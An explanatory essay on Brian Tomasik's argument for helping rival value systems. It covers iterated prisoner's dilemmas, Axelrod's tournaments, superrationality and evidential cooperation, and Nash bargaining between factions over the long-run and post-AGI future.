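# Brian Tomasik's "Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems" and the case for compromise over the future

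## The essay, its author and the game it starts from

*Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* is an essay by the American researcher Brian Tomasik on how people should treat groups whose aims they do not share. Tomasik wrote it in January 2014 and last revised it in October 2017. He uses "value system" to mean a person's or group's ultimate aims, such as reducing suffering or preserving nature. He advises helping rival value systems when doing so takes little sacrifice, even if one cares nothing for them, and stopping if their supporters do not cooperate.

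Tomasik graduated in computer science from Swarthmore College in 2009 and worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine until 2013, when he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank focused on reducing suffering in the long-run future. His writing is based on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. Some people who hold these views think nothing else matters morally, while others also care about happiness or equality but give suffering more weight.

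Volunteers did all the institute's work in 2013, and it spent 28,422 US dollars in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. It took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. Its staff found the old name "confusing and grandiose", according to the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), and kept the word "suffering" out of the new one because academics tend to associate it with activism. For years the institute was a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, and at the end of 2021 it became an independent charity in Britain. Its main ethical concern is still involuntary suffering, which it aims to reduce "with a strong focus on cooperation", according to its *About us* page. Its research now deals with worst-case risks from advanced AI. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two streams of work, one on personality traits in language models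 and one on ways of bargaining that could keep conflict between AI systems from becoming catastrophic.

People who put suffering first are a minority, and many others hope for a future that alarms them. Tomasik's example is space colonization. Its supporters look forward to a great deal of worthwhile life, while someone with his priorities sees a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than Earth could hold. A small group cannot expect to decide the matter alone. It can fight the majority and probably lose, or it can look for changes that matter a lot to it and that the majority would not much mind. The second approach requires the majority's goodwill, so the group has to ask what it owes, or should offer, to people whose plans it dislikes.

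### Two clubs at a fair

Tomasik introduces the problem with a hypothetical example that avoids naming real moral factions. A university holds a fair where many kinds of altruistic groups present their work. One club promotes the text editor Emacs, and another promotes its rival, Vi. Users of the two editors have a long-running, mostly joking feud, but in the example the feud is serious, and each club thinks the other's editor does harm.

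Each club must choose between helping with the general organizing (publicity, tables, refreshments) and improving its own booth. An hour of general organizing brings 10 email signups to Emacs and 10 to Vi. An hour on a club's own booth brings that club 15 signups and the other club none. If each club has one hour, the signups are as follows, with Emacs first in each pair.

| Signups (Emacs, Vi) | Vi helps with organizing | Vi works on its own booth |
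|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps with organizing** | 20, 20 | 10, 25 |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | 25, 10 | 15, 15 |

Each club also dislikes its rival's success, so it subtracts half a point for every signup the rival gets. When both help, for instance, each club gets 20 signups and subtracts 10 points for its rival's 20, which leaves 10.

| Utility (Emacs, Vi) | Vi helps with organizing | Vi works on its own booth |
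|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps with organizing** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

If the Vi club helps, the Emacs club scores 10 by helping too and 20 by working on its own booth. If the Vi club works on its own booth, the Emacs club scores −2.5 by helping and 7.5 by working on its own booth. Either way, the Emacs club gets 10 more points by working on its own booth, and the same is true for the Vi club. So both work on their own booths and get 7.5 each, when they could have got 10 each by both helping.

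Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means taking the action that helps both sides, and defecting means taking the one that gains at the other's expense. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet if both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated. The plain signup counts already have this structure, but the clubs' hostility makes the dilemma harsher. It doubles the temptation to defect, from 5 to 10, and halves what the two sides lose by both defecting, from 5 to 2.5.

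Tomasik criticizes the habit of choosing whatever yields the most per hour or per dollar. That works well for a charity comparing two ways of handing out bed nets, because no opponent is reacting to its choice. The Vi club, however, can react, and it may be back next year.

Tomasik's general rule, which he calls a heuristic, is that anyone who can significantly help another value system, or spare it significant harm, while giving up little should do so. The case is stronger when the other value system is more powerful. If its supporters are defecting, the help should stop until they cooperate again. Tomasik describes each of his arguments for the rule as weak on its own. The first is repeated dealings, and others include reputation and moral uncertainty.

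### What changes when the fair comes round again

Tomasik asks how the Vi team will react next year if Emacs defects this year, but he does not put numbers on the answer. The calculation below extends his example by adding them.

Suppose each club values its own signups at 1 each and its rival's at −w. At w = 0 the clubs are indifferent to each other's signups, Tomasik's case is w = 0.5, and at w = 1 a rival signup is as bad as one's own is good. A club that moves its hour from the booth to general organizing loses 5 signups (10 instead of 15), and its rival gains 10. Helping therefore lowers the club's payoff by 5 + 10w. It raises the rival's by 10 + 5w, because the rival also benefits from the helper's 5 lost signups. Both figures hold whatever the rival does with its own hour.

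Now let p be the chance that there will be another fair, and suppose that the rival answers defection with defection. A club that withholds its help saves 5 + 10w this year. If the fair comes round again, the rival withholds its help in turn, and the club loses 10 + 5w. Helping is the better policy as long as the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

p × (10 + 5w) ≥ 5 + 10w, so p ≥ (5 + 10w) / (10 + 5w)

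This threshold is the same whether the rival retaliates once or permanently, because each further year of defection brings the same saving and the same expected loss a year later.

| Weight on a rival signup (w) | Cost of helping | Worth to the rival | Lowest chance of another round | Average number of fairs at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
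| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 12.5 | 13.75 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | no end |

Clubs that only want signups can cooperate if they have a 50% chance of meeting again, whereas Tomasik's clubs need an 80% chance. If the rivalry is total, the clubs would have to be certain of meeting forever, and they would still gain nothing by cooperating, because mutual help and mutual neglect both have a payoff of zero. Repeated interaction therefore does the least to help people who have the most reason to worry about a rival value system.

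The fair is a hard case for Tomasik's heuristic because a club there gives up 10 points to give its rival 12.5, which is a substantial sacrifice. If the helper loses 1 point and the other side gains 10, a one-in-ten chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation, so even groups that seldom meet can cooperate. Much of the strength of his advice therefore comes from the condition that helping require little sacrifice.

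The calculation also assumes that each club can see what the other did and that neither knows which fair will be the last. If both know, neither has a reason to help at the last fair. That removes the reason to help at the fair before it, and so on back to the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known. The threshold only concerns whether cooperation can last once it exists. Two clubs that each expect the other to defect can go on defecting however likely the next fair is.

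People can sometimes change the game they are in. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends dividing a one-off dilemma into small portions, where possible, and leaving the end uncertain. Tomasik similarly writes that everyone in society has an interest in arrangements that keep their dealings from becoming one-off dilemmas.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tomasik cites political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation* as evidence that repeated play tends towards cooperation. The book's best-known material comes from two computer tournaments.

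In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to send in programs that would play it repeatedly, and fourteen did. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, each program got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none. Steady mutual cooperation therefore earned each program 600 points a match, and steady mutual defection earned it 200. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points.

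Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average score of 504 and was the simplest entry. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The top eight programs were all "nice", which Axelrod used more narrowly than Tomasik does, to mean never being the first to defect. For the second tournament, Axelrod gave entrants an analysis of the first and did not tell them how long the matches would be. Sixty-three programs took part, and tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand. Tomasik's heuristic follows the same pattern of helping first, stopping when the other side takes advantage, and resuming when it cooperates again.

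Later researchers have asked how much the result depended on Axelrod's setup. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) They noted that tit for tat can never outscore the player it faces, so it came last when ranked by matches won. They then split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these contests, while the program that had originally come second won 30%.

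They also confirmed Axelrod's observation that two low-ranking programs had acted as kingmakers. Tit for tat scored 597 points against each of them, while the third-place program scored 433 against one and 158 against the other. The format made a large difference to which nice program finished first, but one of the eight nice programs won in 99.7% of the redesigned contests.

The code for the first tournament is lost, but most of the entries to the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the old programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate variant of tit for tat, won 31%, so Axelrod's tournament could easily have had a different winner with different random numbers. Programs cooperated 75% of the time on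 average, which is not surprising, because many entrants knew tit for tat had won the first tournament and had written programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

Tit for tat does worse against less cooperative programs. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a field of 272 programs, the highest-placed of those entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Eleven of the fifteen programs above it had been developed through automated training. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a different field of 176 programs, in which tit for tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn at random from 195 programs and found no program that did well under all conditions.

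The winners in the field of 272 programs cooperated with one another and appear to have exploited weaker opponents. This is a reason to stay willing to retaliate while being nice, and it supports Tomasik's insistence on withdrawing help from a side that defects.

Mistakes are a more awkward problem for him. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first copies the retaliation, and the cycle can continue long after the original mistake. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of each move being flipped. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. Glynatsi and colleagues found that more cooperative programs tended to rank higher in tournaments without errors and lower in tournaments with them. They still advise players facing errors to be generous by letting some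 defections pass, but not to cooperate more than the rest of the field does.

Groups with different values often misread each other, and a clumsy article or a missed meeting can look like hostility. A group that cut off all help at the first apparent defection would start feuds by accident. Under Tomasik's rule, a group resumes helping once the other side cooperates, but he does not say how much apparent defection it should overlook before it stops.

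A further complication comes from William Press and Freeman Dyson, who showed in 2012 that a player can fix a linear relation between the two sides' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. The trick is to choose the right probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. An extortionate player uses this to claim a multiple of the other's gains. If mutual defection pays 1 and the multiple is 3, then

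(extortioner's score − 1) = 3 × (victim's score − 1)

The victim can still raise its own score by cooperating more, but every improvement benefits the extortioner three times as much.

Such strategies have mostly disappointed in tournaments. When Knight and colleagues added programs from an earlier contest built around Press and Dyson's discovery, the rankings of those using it varied widely. The overall winner was a generous member of the same family, and tit for tat came fourth. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that extortioners fail because they try to exploit everybody and cannot return to cooperation with opponents strong enough to resist.

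People may be easier to extort than programs. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against either an extortionate or a generous computer program. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated with both at similar rates. In long games where the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate program scored higher than the generous one, and more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The subjects could have punished the program only by lowering their own scores. A small group dealing with a rival it cannot influence has the same difficulty, because if it stops cooperating over unfair terms, it also loses whatever it still gained from them.

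## The reasons for helping rival values, and how far they reach

Repeated dealings give a group a reason to help its rival only if the two expect to meet again and each can see what the other did. Tomasik gives eight other reasons. Four (gratitude, reputation, norms and global cooperation) depend mostly on other people noticing the help. The other four (common sense, utilitarian concern for what people want, moral uncertainty and superrationality) would still apply if nobody found out.

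### Reasons that need an audience

People feel grateful to those who help them, often even after they have nothing more to gain. Tomasik regards such emotions as a way of making credible commitments. Someone who feels bound to return a favour will probably return it even at the last fair, when a calculating player would not. But gratitude is felt by individuals, and a value system has many supporters who come and go. The president of the Vi club may remember who set up the tables, but may be replaced next year by someone who wasn't there.

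A group with a reputation for fairness can expect a better hearing even from groups it has never dealt with. But some of its own supporters will see helping a rival as disloyalty. A donor to the Emacs club, for example, might well ask why it spent an hour getting signups for Vi.

Tomasik also argues that society would be better, even by one's own values, if everyone helped other value systems when doing so required little sacrifice. That alone gives no group a reason to start, since each would gain most by ignoring the rule while everyone else followed it. He therefore also has to claim that cooperating strengthens a norm and defecting weakens it. His evidence is a passage on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many reluctant states joined in the 1980s and 1990s as membership became "the right thing to do". Those states also had practical reasons to join, such as access to civilian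 nuclear technology, and a club at a fair has far less influence than a government.

Tomasik hopes that tolerance between groups will also make international peace more likely, and he thinks a more cooperative world could contain much less suffering. He admits that any one group's contribution is tiny, so his argument relies on the stakes being large enough to make up for it. He estimates neither the contribution nor the stakes, so readers cannot tell how large a sacrifice the argument would justify.

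### Reasons that hold in private

Most people find it obvious that they should help others when doing so requires little sacrifice, and they teach this rule to small children. Tomasik takes the rule's popularity as a sign that it works. But children learn it for dealing with playmates, and it is a less reliable guide for dealing with people who seem to be doing serious harm. Each club in his example sees the other that way.

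Utilitarians have a more direct reason. If many people hate an outcome, their unhappiness counts against it, even if a utilitarian sees nothing else wrong with it. Preference utilitarians also count people's wishes about the world, even when those people never learn whether the wishes came true. Tomasik doubts that this is enough to make anyone nice to other value systems, because animals and future generations matter far more in total than people alive today.

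Moral uncertainty is the possibility that your values are mistaken. With different genes and upbringing, you would have held values you now oppose, and you may still come to hold them. Tomasik adds that other people's beliefs are some evidence of what you would believe if you were better informed. The point about upbringing is weak on its own, since a different childhood could also have given you false beliefs about medicine. The point about evidence is better, but it will not persuade people who see their values simply as what they care about, rather than something they could get wrong. Tomasik says his case does not depend on it.

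### Superrationality

The Center on Long-Term Risk's version of the essay credits its section on superrationality to Caspar Oesterheld. Superrationality means cooperating because agents who reason as you do will probably make the same choice. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who tested the idea in a game with friends and colleagues in 1983.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a simplified version. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players 2 dollars, while defecting gives the defector 5 dollars. Whatever the others do, a player earns 5 dollars more by defecting. Yet each player gets 38 dollars if everyone cooperates and only 5 if everyone defects. If the other 19 players are exact copies of you, they will choose whatever you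 choose, so these are the only possible results. Cooperating then looks like the better choice, even though it does not cause anyone else to cooperate.

Real people are not copies, so Oesterheld works out how similar two players have to be. Let d be the chance that the other player cooperates if you do, minus the chance that they cooperate if you do not. Cooperating is worthwhile if

d × (benefit to the other player) > cost to yourself

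In Tomasik's example of two clubs, a club that helps loses 10 points and its rival gains 12.5. Helping therefore makes sense only if d, how much more likely the rival is to help if the club helps than if it doesn't, is above 0.8. If the clubs are equally likely to match each other's help and each other's defection, each must think the other is more than 90% likely to choose as it does. If the helper lost only 1 point and the rival gained 10, d would only have to be above 0.1, which means a more than 55% chance of matching.

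Oesterheld doubts that this reasoning applies to most dealings between people on Earth. People usually know something about why others act, and the more they know, the less they can infer from their own choice about what others will do. People deciding whether to pull a stranger out of a river don't think about superrationality, so someone who attempts the rescue for superrational reasons learns nothing from that decision about what others would do. People also tend to meet repeatedly, which makes ordinary reciprocity more important.

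In Hofstadter's own game, 14 people defected and six cooperated. One of the six had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to list him as a defector. Oesterheld cites studies that give some contrary evidence. In them, 97% of players defected when told that the other player had defected and 84% when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when told nothing. This would make sense if people treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's. The standard explanation is that they were irrational, and Oesterheld leans towards the view that treating one's choice as evidence in this way has little influence on everyday life.

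He restores the argument by applying it to civilizations throughout the universe. Several cosmological theories imply that the universe extends far beyond what anyone can observe, perhaps infinitely far, and it probably contains a vast number of civilizations that can never contact one another. Some of their inhabitants will think about decisions as you do but have different aims. If there are a billion such agents, and your cooperation makes each one 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

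Suppose someone who only wants to reduce suffering lives where little of it is left. They can reduce it by 1 more unit, or produce 100 units of what other agents value, such as art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a fascinating world full of neglected suffering and faces the same choice in reverse. If they reason alike, each can expect to do better by their own values if they help the other's cause.

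Oesterheld's argument gives a reason to help rival value systems on Earth, because agents far away may share those values and care about what happens here. Tomasik advises helping powerful groups more and no longer helping those that defect. But on Oesterheld's argument, the benefit in return never comes from the local group, so its power and conduct matter much less than how many similar reasoners elsewhere share its values.

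The argument also needs a decision theory under which a choice can be worth making because of what it indicates about other people's choices. Causal decision theory rejects this, because it counts only what an action causes. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already either put money in a box or left it empty, based on what it expects you to do. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal theory's answer and 20% gave the opposite answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with the causal theory.

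Oesterheld lists five conditions that must hold in addition to his decision theory being right. The agents must care about outcomes and not just their own thoughts and actions, and that care must extend to places they will never see. Others must be able to work out what the agents value and have some power to promote it. Cooperation must also leave everyone better off.

Later writers call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows how much depends on who the similar reasoners are. In one of his examples, two groups with different values start with equal resources, and returns follow a square root, so that four times the resources achieve twice as much. Let p be the chance that a similar reasoner belongs to the other group. In the symmetric case, the best agreement raises each side's expected results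 by

√(1 + (p / (1 − p))²) − 1

If p is one half, each group devotes half its resources to the other's aims and gains 41%. If p is a quarter, each devotes a tenth and gains about 5%. If p is a tenth, each devotes about 1% and gains 0.6%. The size of the universe does not change these percentages, because when a group decides to help others, its like-minded counterparts elsewhere also spend less on their shared aims, so the losses grow along with the gains. If p is a tenth, helping is worthwhile only if the other group gains at least nine times what the helper loses.

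Sceptics think p may be very small. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. The institute lists this essay among its own research. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts the theory but sees no reason for it to change one's priorities. For two people's decisions to be linked, they need compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing evidence and compatible evidence to begin with. Buhler thinks even the same person on two different days could fail this test. Agents who pass it will then either share your values, leaving nothing to trade, or have values you cannot predict.

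To the first possibility, Oesterheld replies that people can agree about decision theory and still want very different things, as Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky do. On the second, he grants that it seems impossible at present to say what distant agents would want us to do about mass surveillance or the death penalty, though he thinks the study of evolution and culture can give rough guesses. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to the subject, still argues that people should cooperate in this way.

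In practice, Oesterheld mostly recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and leaving the harder work to wiser descendants. Superrationality therefore adds little to the reasons someone already has for being nice to a rival group today.

### Cheating in secret

Tomasik concedes that his stronger reasons mostly apply only when others can see what a group does. He still thinks a group should not harm rival value systems when nobody will find out, because one slip could ruin its reputation and deception can show in ways the deceiver does not notice. He thinks it best to be someone who really wants to help, and he doubts that ideas like karma and the Golden Rule would be so widespread if following them were a poor way to succeed socially. He also objects to concealment itself, so he thinks a group that decides not to cooperate should not go out of its way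 to hide it.

The argument from exposure depends on the chance that cheating is discovered. If a favour requires giving up 1 unit of value and the goodwill at stake is worth 200, cheating is a mistake as soon as that chance exceeds 0.5%. The argument is strong for the favours Tomasik has in mind, which require little sacrifice, and it weakens as the sacrifice grows or discovery becomes less likely.

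Tomasik goes further and treats avoiding serious harm to other value systems as a weak "ethical injunction", a rule to follow even when breaking it seems beneficial. He ranks it below the rules against lying and stealing, because nobody can avoid acting against other people's values to some extent. An injunction makes sense if people who are tempted to cheat tend to underestimate the risk. But this argument still depends on which policy has the best results, so it would not apply to someone who could be certain of secrecy. The popularity of the Golden Rule does not settle whether such a person should follow it either, because people have reason to teach it to others whether or not they follow it themselves.

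If a defection is certain to stay hidden, only the private reasons count against it. If Oesterheld is right, secrecy makes no difference, because someone who cheats in secret should expect similar agents elsewhere to do the same. For people who reject this argument and feel no moral uncertainty or concern for their rivals' wishes, Tomasik's case depends on the risk of being caught, which is usually a good enough reason not to cheat.

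### How nice to be

The other side may also openly accept help and give nothing back. Tomasik recommends trying cooperation first anyway, since a group that expects defection may provoke it. His example of taking this too far is Barack Obama, who, as Tomasik reads it, repeatedly tried to compromise with the Republicans, while the Democrats made concessions and got nothing in return. He concludes that when niceness keeps failing, one has to go on the offensive. He does not discuss any particular negotiation, and someone who thinks Obama was trying to impress voters would draw a different lesson. Tomasik adds that people with popular positions often do well to stand firm, but this is little help to those who put suffering first, because their position is not popular.

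When there are many players, withdrawing help also punishes those who cooperated. In Oesterheld's version of the Hofstadter game, a player who defects to punish one defector takes 2 dollars from each of the other 19 players. An essay by sbehmer (2020) argues that altruists face this kind of dilemma more often than they realize. People trying to do good face a public goods problem, in which each is tempted to leave the shared work to others, so unless their values agree completely they are playing a prisoner's dilemma.

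Checking that the other side has kept its part of a bargain can take a lot of work. A favour from a business partner is easy to see, but a large organization's change of policy has diffuse effects, and the organization might have made the change anyway. Tomasik suggests, for example, that people who want to reduce suffering should accept space colonization if its supporters work harder to reduce the suffering it would cause. The supporters can easily see whether their critics have stopped objecting, but the critics would find it much harder to tell whether any new precautions were a response to their restraint. For small favours, negotiating and checking may take more effort than the favour is worth.

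These problems affect how much a group should give up. Suppose the helper loses C by doing a favour and the recipient gains B. If agreements were always kept and benefits were as easy to transfer as money, a group should help whenever B is larger than C. The recipient could compensate the helper for C and they could share the remaining B − C, so maximizing the total benefit would leave both better off.

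In practice, repayment is uncertain. If it comes with probability r, and the recipient never returns more than the favour was worth, the helper can expect at most r × B. Helping then pays only if

r × B > C

If half of all favours are not repaid, a favour has to give the recipient more than twice what the helper gives up, and more still if the recipient wants to keep some of the gain. Tomasik points out that people often assume a helper shares their cause, so they may not feel they owe anything. He suggests looking at how people strike this balance in real life, and does not propose a threshold.

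### Considerate communities and the risk of conflict

Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, in *Considering Considerateness* (2017), argue that communities of people trying to do good should be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires. They wrote for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. According to extracts published by Giving Compass, considerate people let how others would like to be treated guide their personal dealings to a notable degree.

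The direct benefits of friendliness and reliability are usually small. The larger benefits come from trust and reputation, and belonging to a community multiplies them. Considerate members find it easier to work together, and outsiders judge the whole community by how its members behave. Rudeness also does more harm in a community, since one member's conduct can damage everyone's work.

Readers of the paper's announcement pointed out that a norm of considerateness could backfire. If considerate people hesitate to bother busy, influential people, only inconsiderate people will ask them for help. Others may exploit the norm by threatening to leave over minor matters unless they get their way. Schubert and colleagues accept that considerateness has costs and exceptions. Their argument does not require anyone to compromise on aims, so a group could always be polite while opposing everything its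 rivals wanted.

Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, asks for more, including both common decency and a willingness to compromise with people who hold different values. Like Schubert and colleagues, he expects friendliness to attract supporters and help them work together. He adds that suffering-focused groups have more allies than they may think, because most people would prevent intense suffering if they had to give up almost nothing to do so, and everyone can agree that the worst s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) are worth avoiding. Hostility could lose this support. He thinks people are hostile anyway partly because attacking outsiders shows commitment to their own side.

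Vinding's most distinctive argument starts from his belief that the most worrying s-risks come from what agents choose to do, and that most of these would result from conflict or animosity. Polarization, hatred and revenge could make them more likely. A small movement's conduct probably has little effect on how polarized the world is, and Vinding says only that a conciliatory approach is "probably helpful". But a movement has more control over whether it makes enemies. He warns that if altruists are needlessly antagonistic, people who want revenge may target what those altruists care about, and few others would care enough to protect it.

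## Bargaining over the future instead of fighting for all of it

Small favours can keep rival groups on friendly terms, but they don't settle whose values will shape the long-run future. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, written six months before his advice on being nice, Tomasik (2013) argues that groups fighting for control of the future can often each achieve more of what they value if they agree to share control.

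### Ecologists and animal welfarists

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match humans at most tasks. The winner will control everything reachable from Earth, leaving the loser with nothing. The ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The welfarists want to greatly reduce that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitats.

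Tomasik scores the outcomes by each side's own values, with 100 for total victory and 0 for defeat. If the sides are evenly matched, fighting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each.

The welfarists could offer to eliminate only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of everything for the sake of diversity, and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

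The two scores can add up to more than 100 because the sides care about different things. Many ecologists value variety and large, majestic animals more than multitudes of termites, so the welfarists can remove much suffering before the ecologists mind very much. If the welfarists removed animals at random, the ecologists might be left with a score of about 40 and would do better to fight.

To illustrate how the scores trade off, Tomasik uses a curve on which A is the welfarists' score and D the ecologists':

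D = 100 − A²/100

Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by only 1 point, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 19. If both sides get the same score, each gets about 61.8. The numbers are invented, and real ecologists might be harder to please. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to have predators in his woods even if he never sees them and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". The more ecologists feel that way, the less the two sides can gain from compromise.

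### When one side is stronger

Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting is now worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. This pair of scores is the disagreement point, which is what each side can expect without a deal. Neither side will accept less, but that still leaves many possible deals, ranging from 96 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists to 80 for the ecologists and 44.7 for the welfarists.

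The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such deals. His bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

(A − 20) × (D − 80) = (A − 20) × (20 − A²/100)

| Welfarists' score (A) | Ecologists' score (D) | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.2 | 6 | 13.2 | 79.4 |
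| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 118.5 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 | 8.4 | 118.2 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

Tomasik calculates the product at intervals of 2 points and puts the best deal near A = 34 and D = 88. Setting the slope of the product to zero gives 3A² − 40A − 2000 = 0, so the exact maximum is at A = 33.3 and D = 88.9.

The two sides' points measure different things, so the welfarists' larger gain in points doesn't mean they got the better deal. Multiplying all of one side's scores by ten would not change Nash's choice of deal. Nothing forces the bargainers to settle on that deal, either. If the ecologists insist on 91 and the welfarists believe them, the welfarists do best to accept 30.

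On the same curve, welfarists with only a 5% chance of winning would get about 14.7 under Nash's solution, nearly three times what they could expect from fighting, and the ecologists would still get 97.8. That is encouraging for people who put suffering first, since they are a small minority. But the result depends on the shape of this curve, where the majority loses almost nothing by making its first concessions to a minority.

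### Power and fairness

A group's share in these deals depends on its chance of winning a fight, however good or bad its cause. Tomasik acknowledges that this conflicts with the common intuition that fairness and democracy require giving everyone an equal say, but he sees no way to avoid the fact that "those with more power get more of what they want". People can still give every creature equal weight in their own values, but they can't expect a stronger faction to accept a bargain that leaves it worse off than fighting would.

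This reply explains why factions will bargain according to power, but it doesn't make the result just. The wild animals in the example have no chance of winning anything, and they benefit only because some humans with power care about them. The 2026 forum post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* raises a related objection to a scenario in which people's wealth before AGI determines who permanently owns the resources of space.

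A movement's bargaining power can also change. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a great deal, so he would not make an early deal for too little. He compares this choice to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and within two years the company was worth less than that.

Waiting has another drawback, described in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. A deal to share the future is a kind of insurance, so it has to be made before the outcome is known. As the odds become more lopsided, the likely winner has less reason to share, so on average the gains from a deal shrink with time. A small movement that expects to grow therefore has to weigh a better bargaining position later against the chance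 that someone else will have won by then.

A side's bargaining power depends on what it can offer the other side as well as on its odds of winning. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and another, half as powerful, that wants as many staples as possible. The obvious split gives the staple maker one third of all resources. But if the staple maker knows how to fit paperclips inside its staples, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third.

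### Values that leave little to trade

Without that trick, the paperclip and staple makers have no reason to bargain. Their values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them, so the paperclip maker values a guaranteed two thirds of the universe the same as a two-thirds chance of getting all of it. Tomasik notes that they gain nothing from compromise if their aims are mutually exclusive and they don't mind risk.

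Some agents would prefer to fight. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2 to this person, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. They would need a guaranteed share of about 71% to give up the gamble, and two such people can't both have that. He thinks these views are rare.

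Most people have the opposite attitude to resources, and they gain the most from a deal. The Forethought essay gives an example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of dominating the other. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, but they could agree to take 5,000 each. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the deal gives it. A country with linear values would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and so slightly prefer it to the deal.

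*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines how far such bargains could take humanity towards a nearly ideal future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the gains could be enormous. If most people want an ordinary sort of utopia and a minority want as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. People who want to use the same resources differently can also look for a hybrid. For example, those who value only bliss and those who value mainly wisdom might create a society of beings with plenty of both.

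But MacAskill and Moorhouse think large gains are unlikely between people with linear values, because the best use of a galaxy according to one such view will probably be nearly worthless according to another. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who both care about worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that linear values will become more common as people get richer, because people will already have met the wants that are easy to satisfy.

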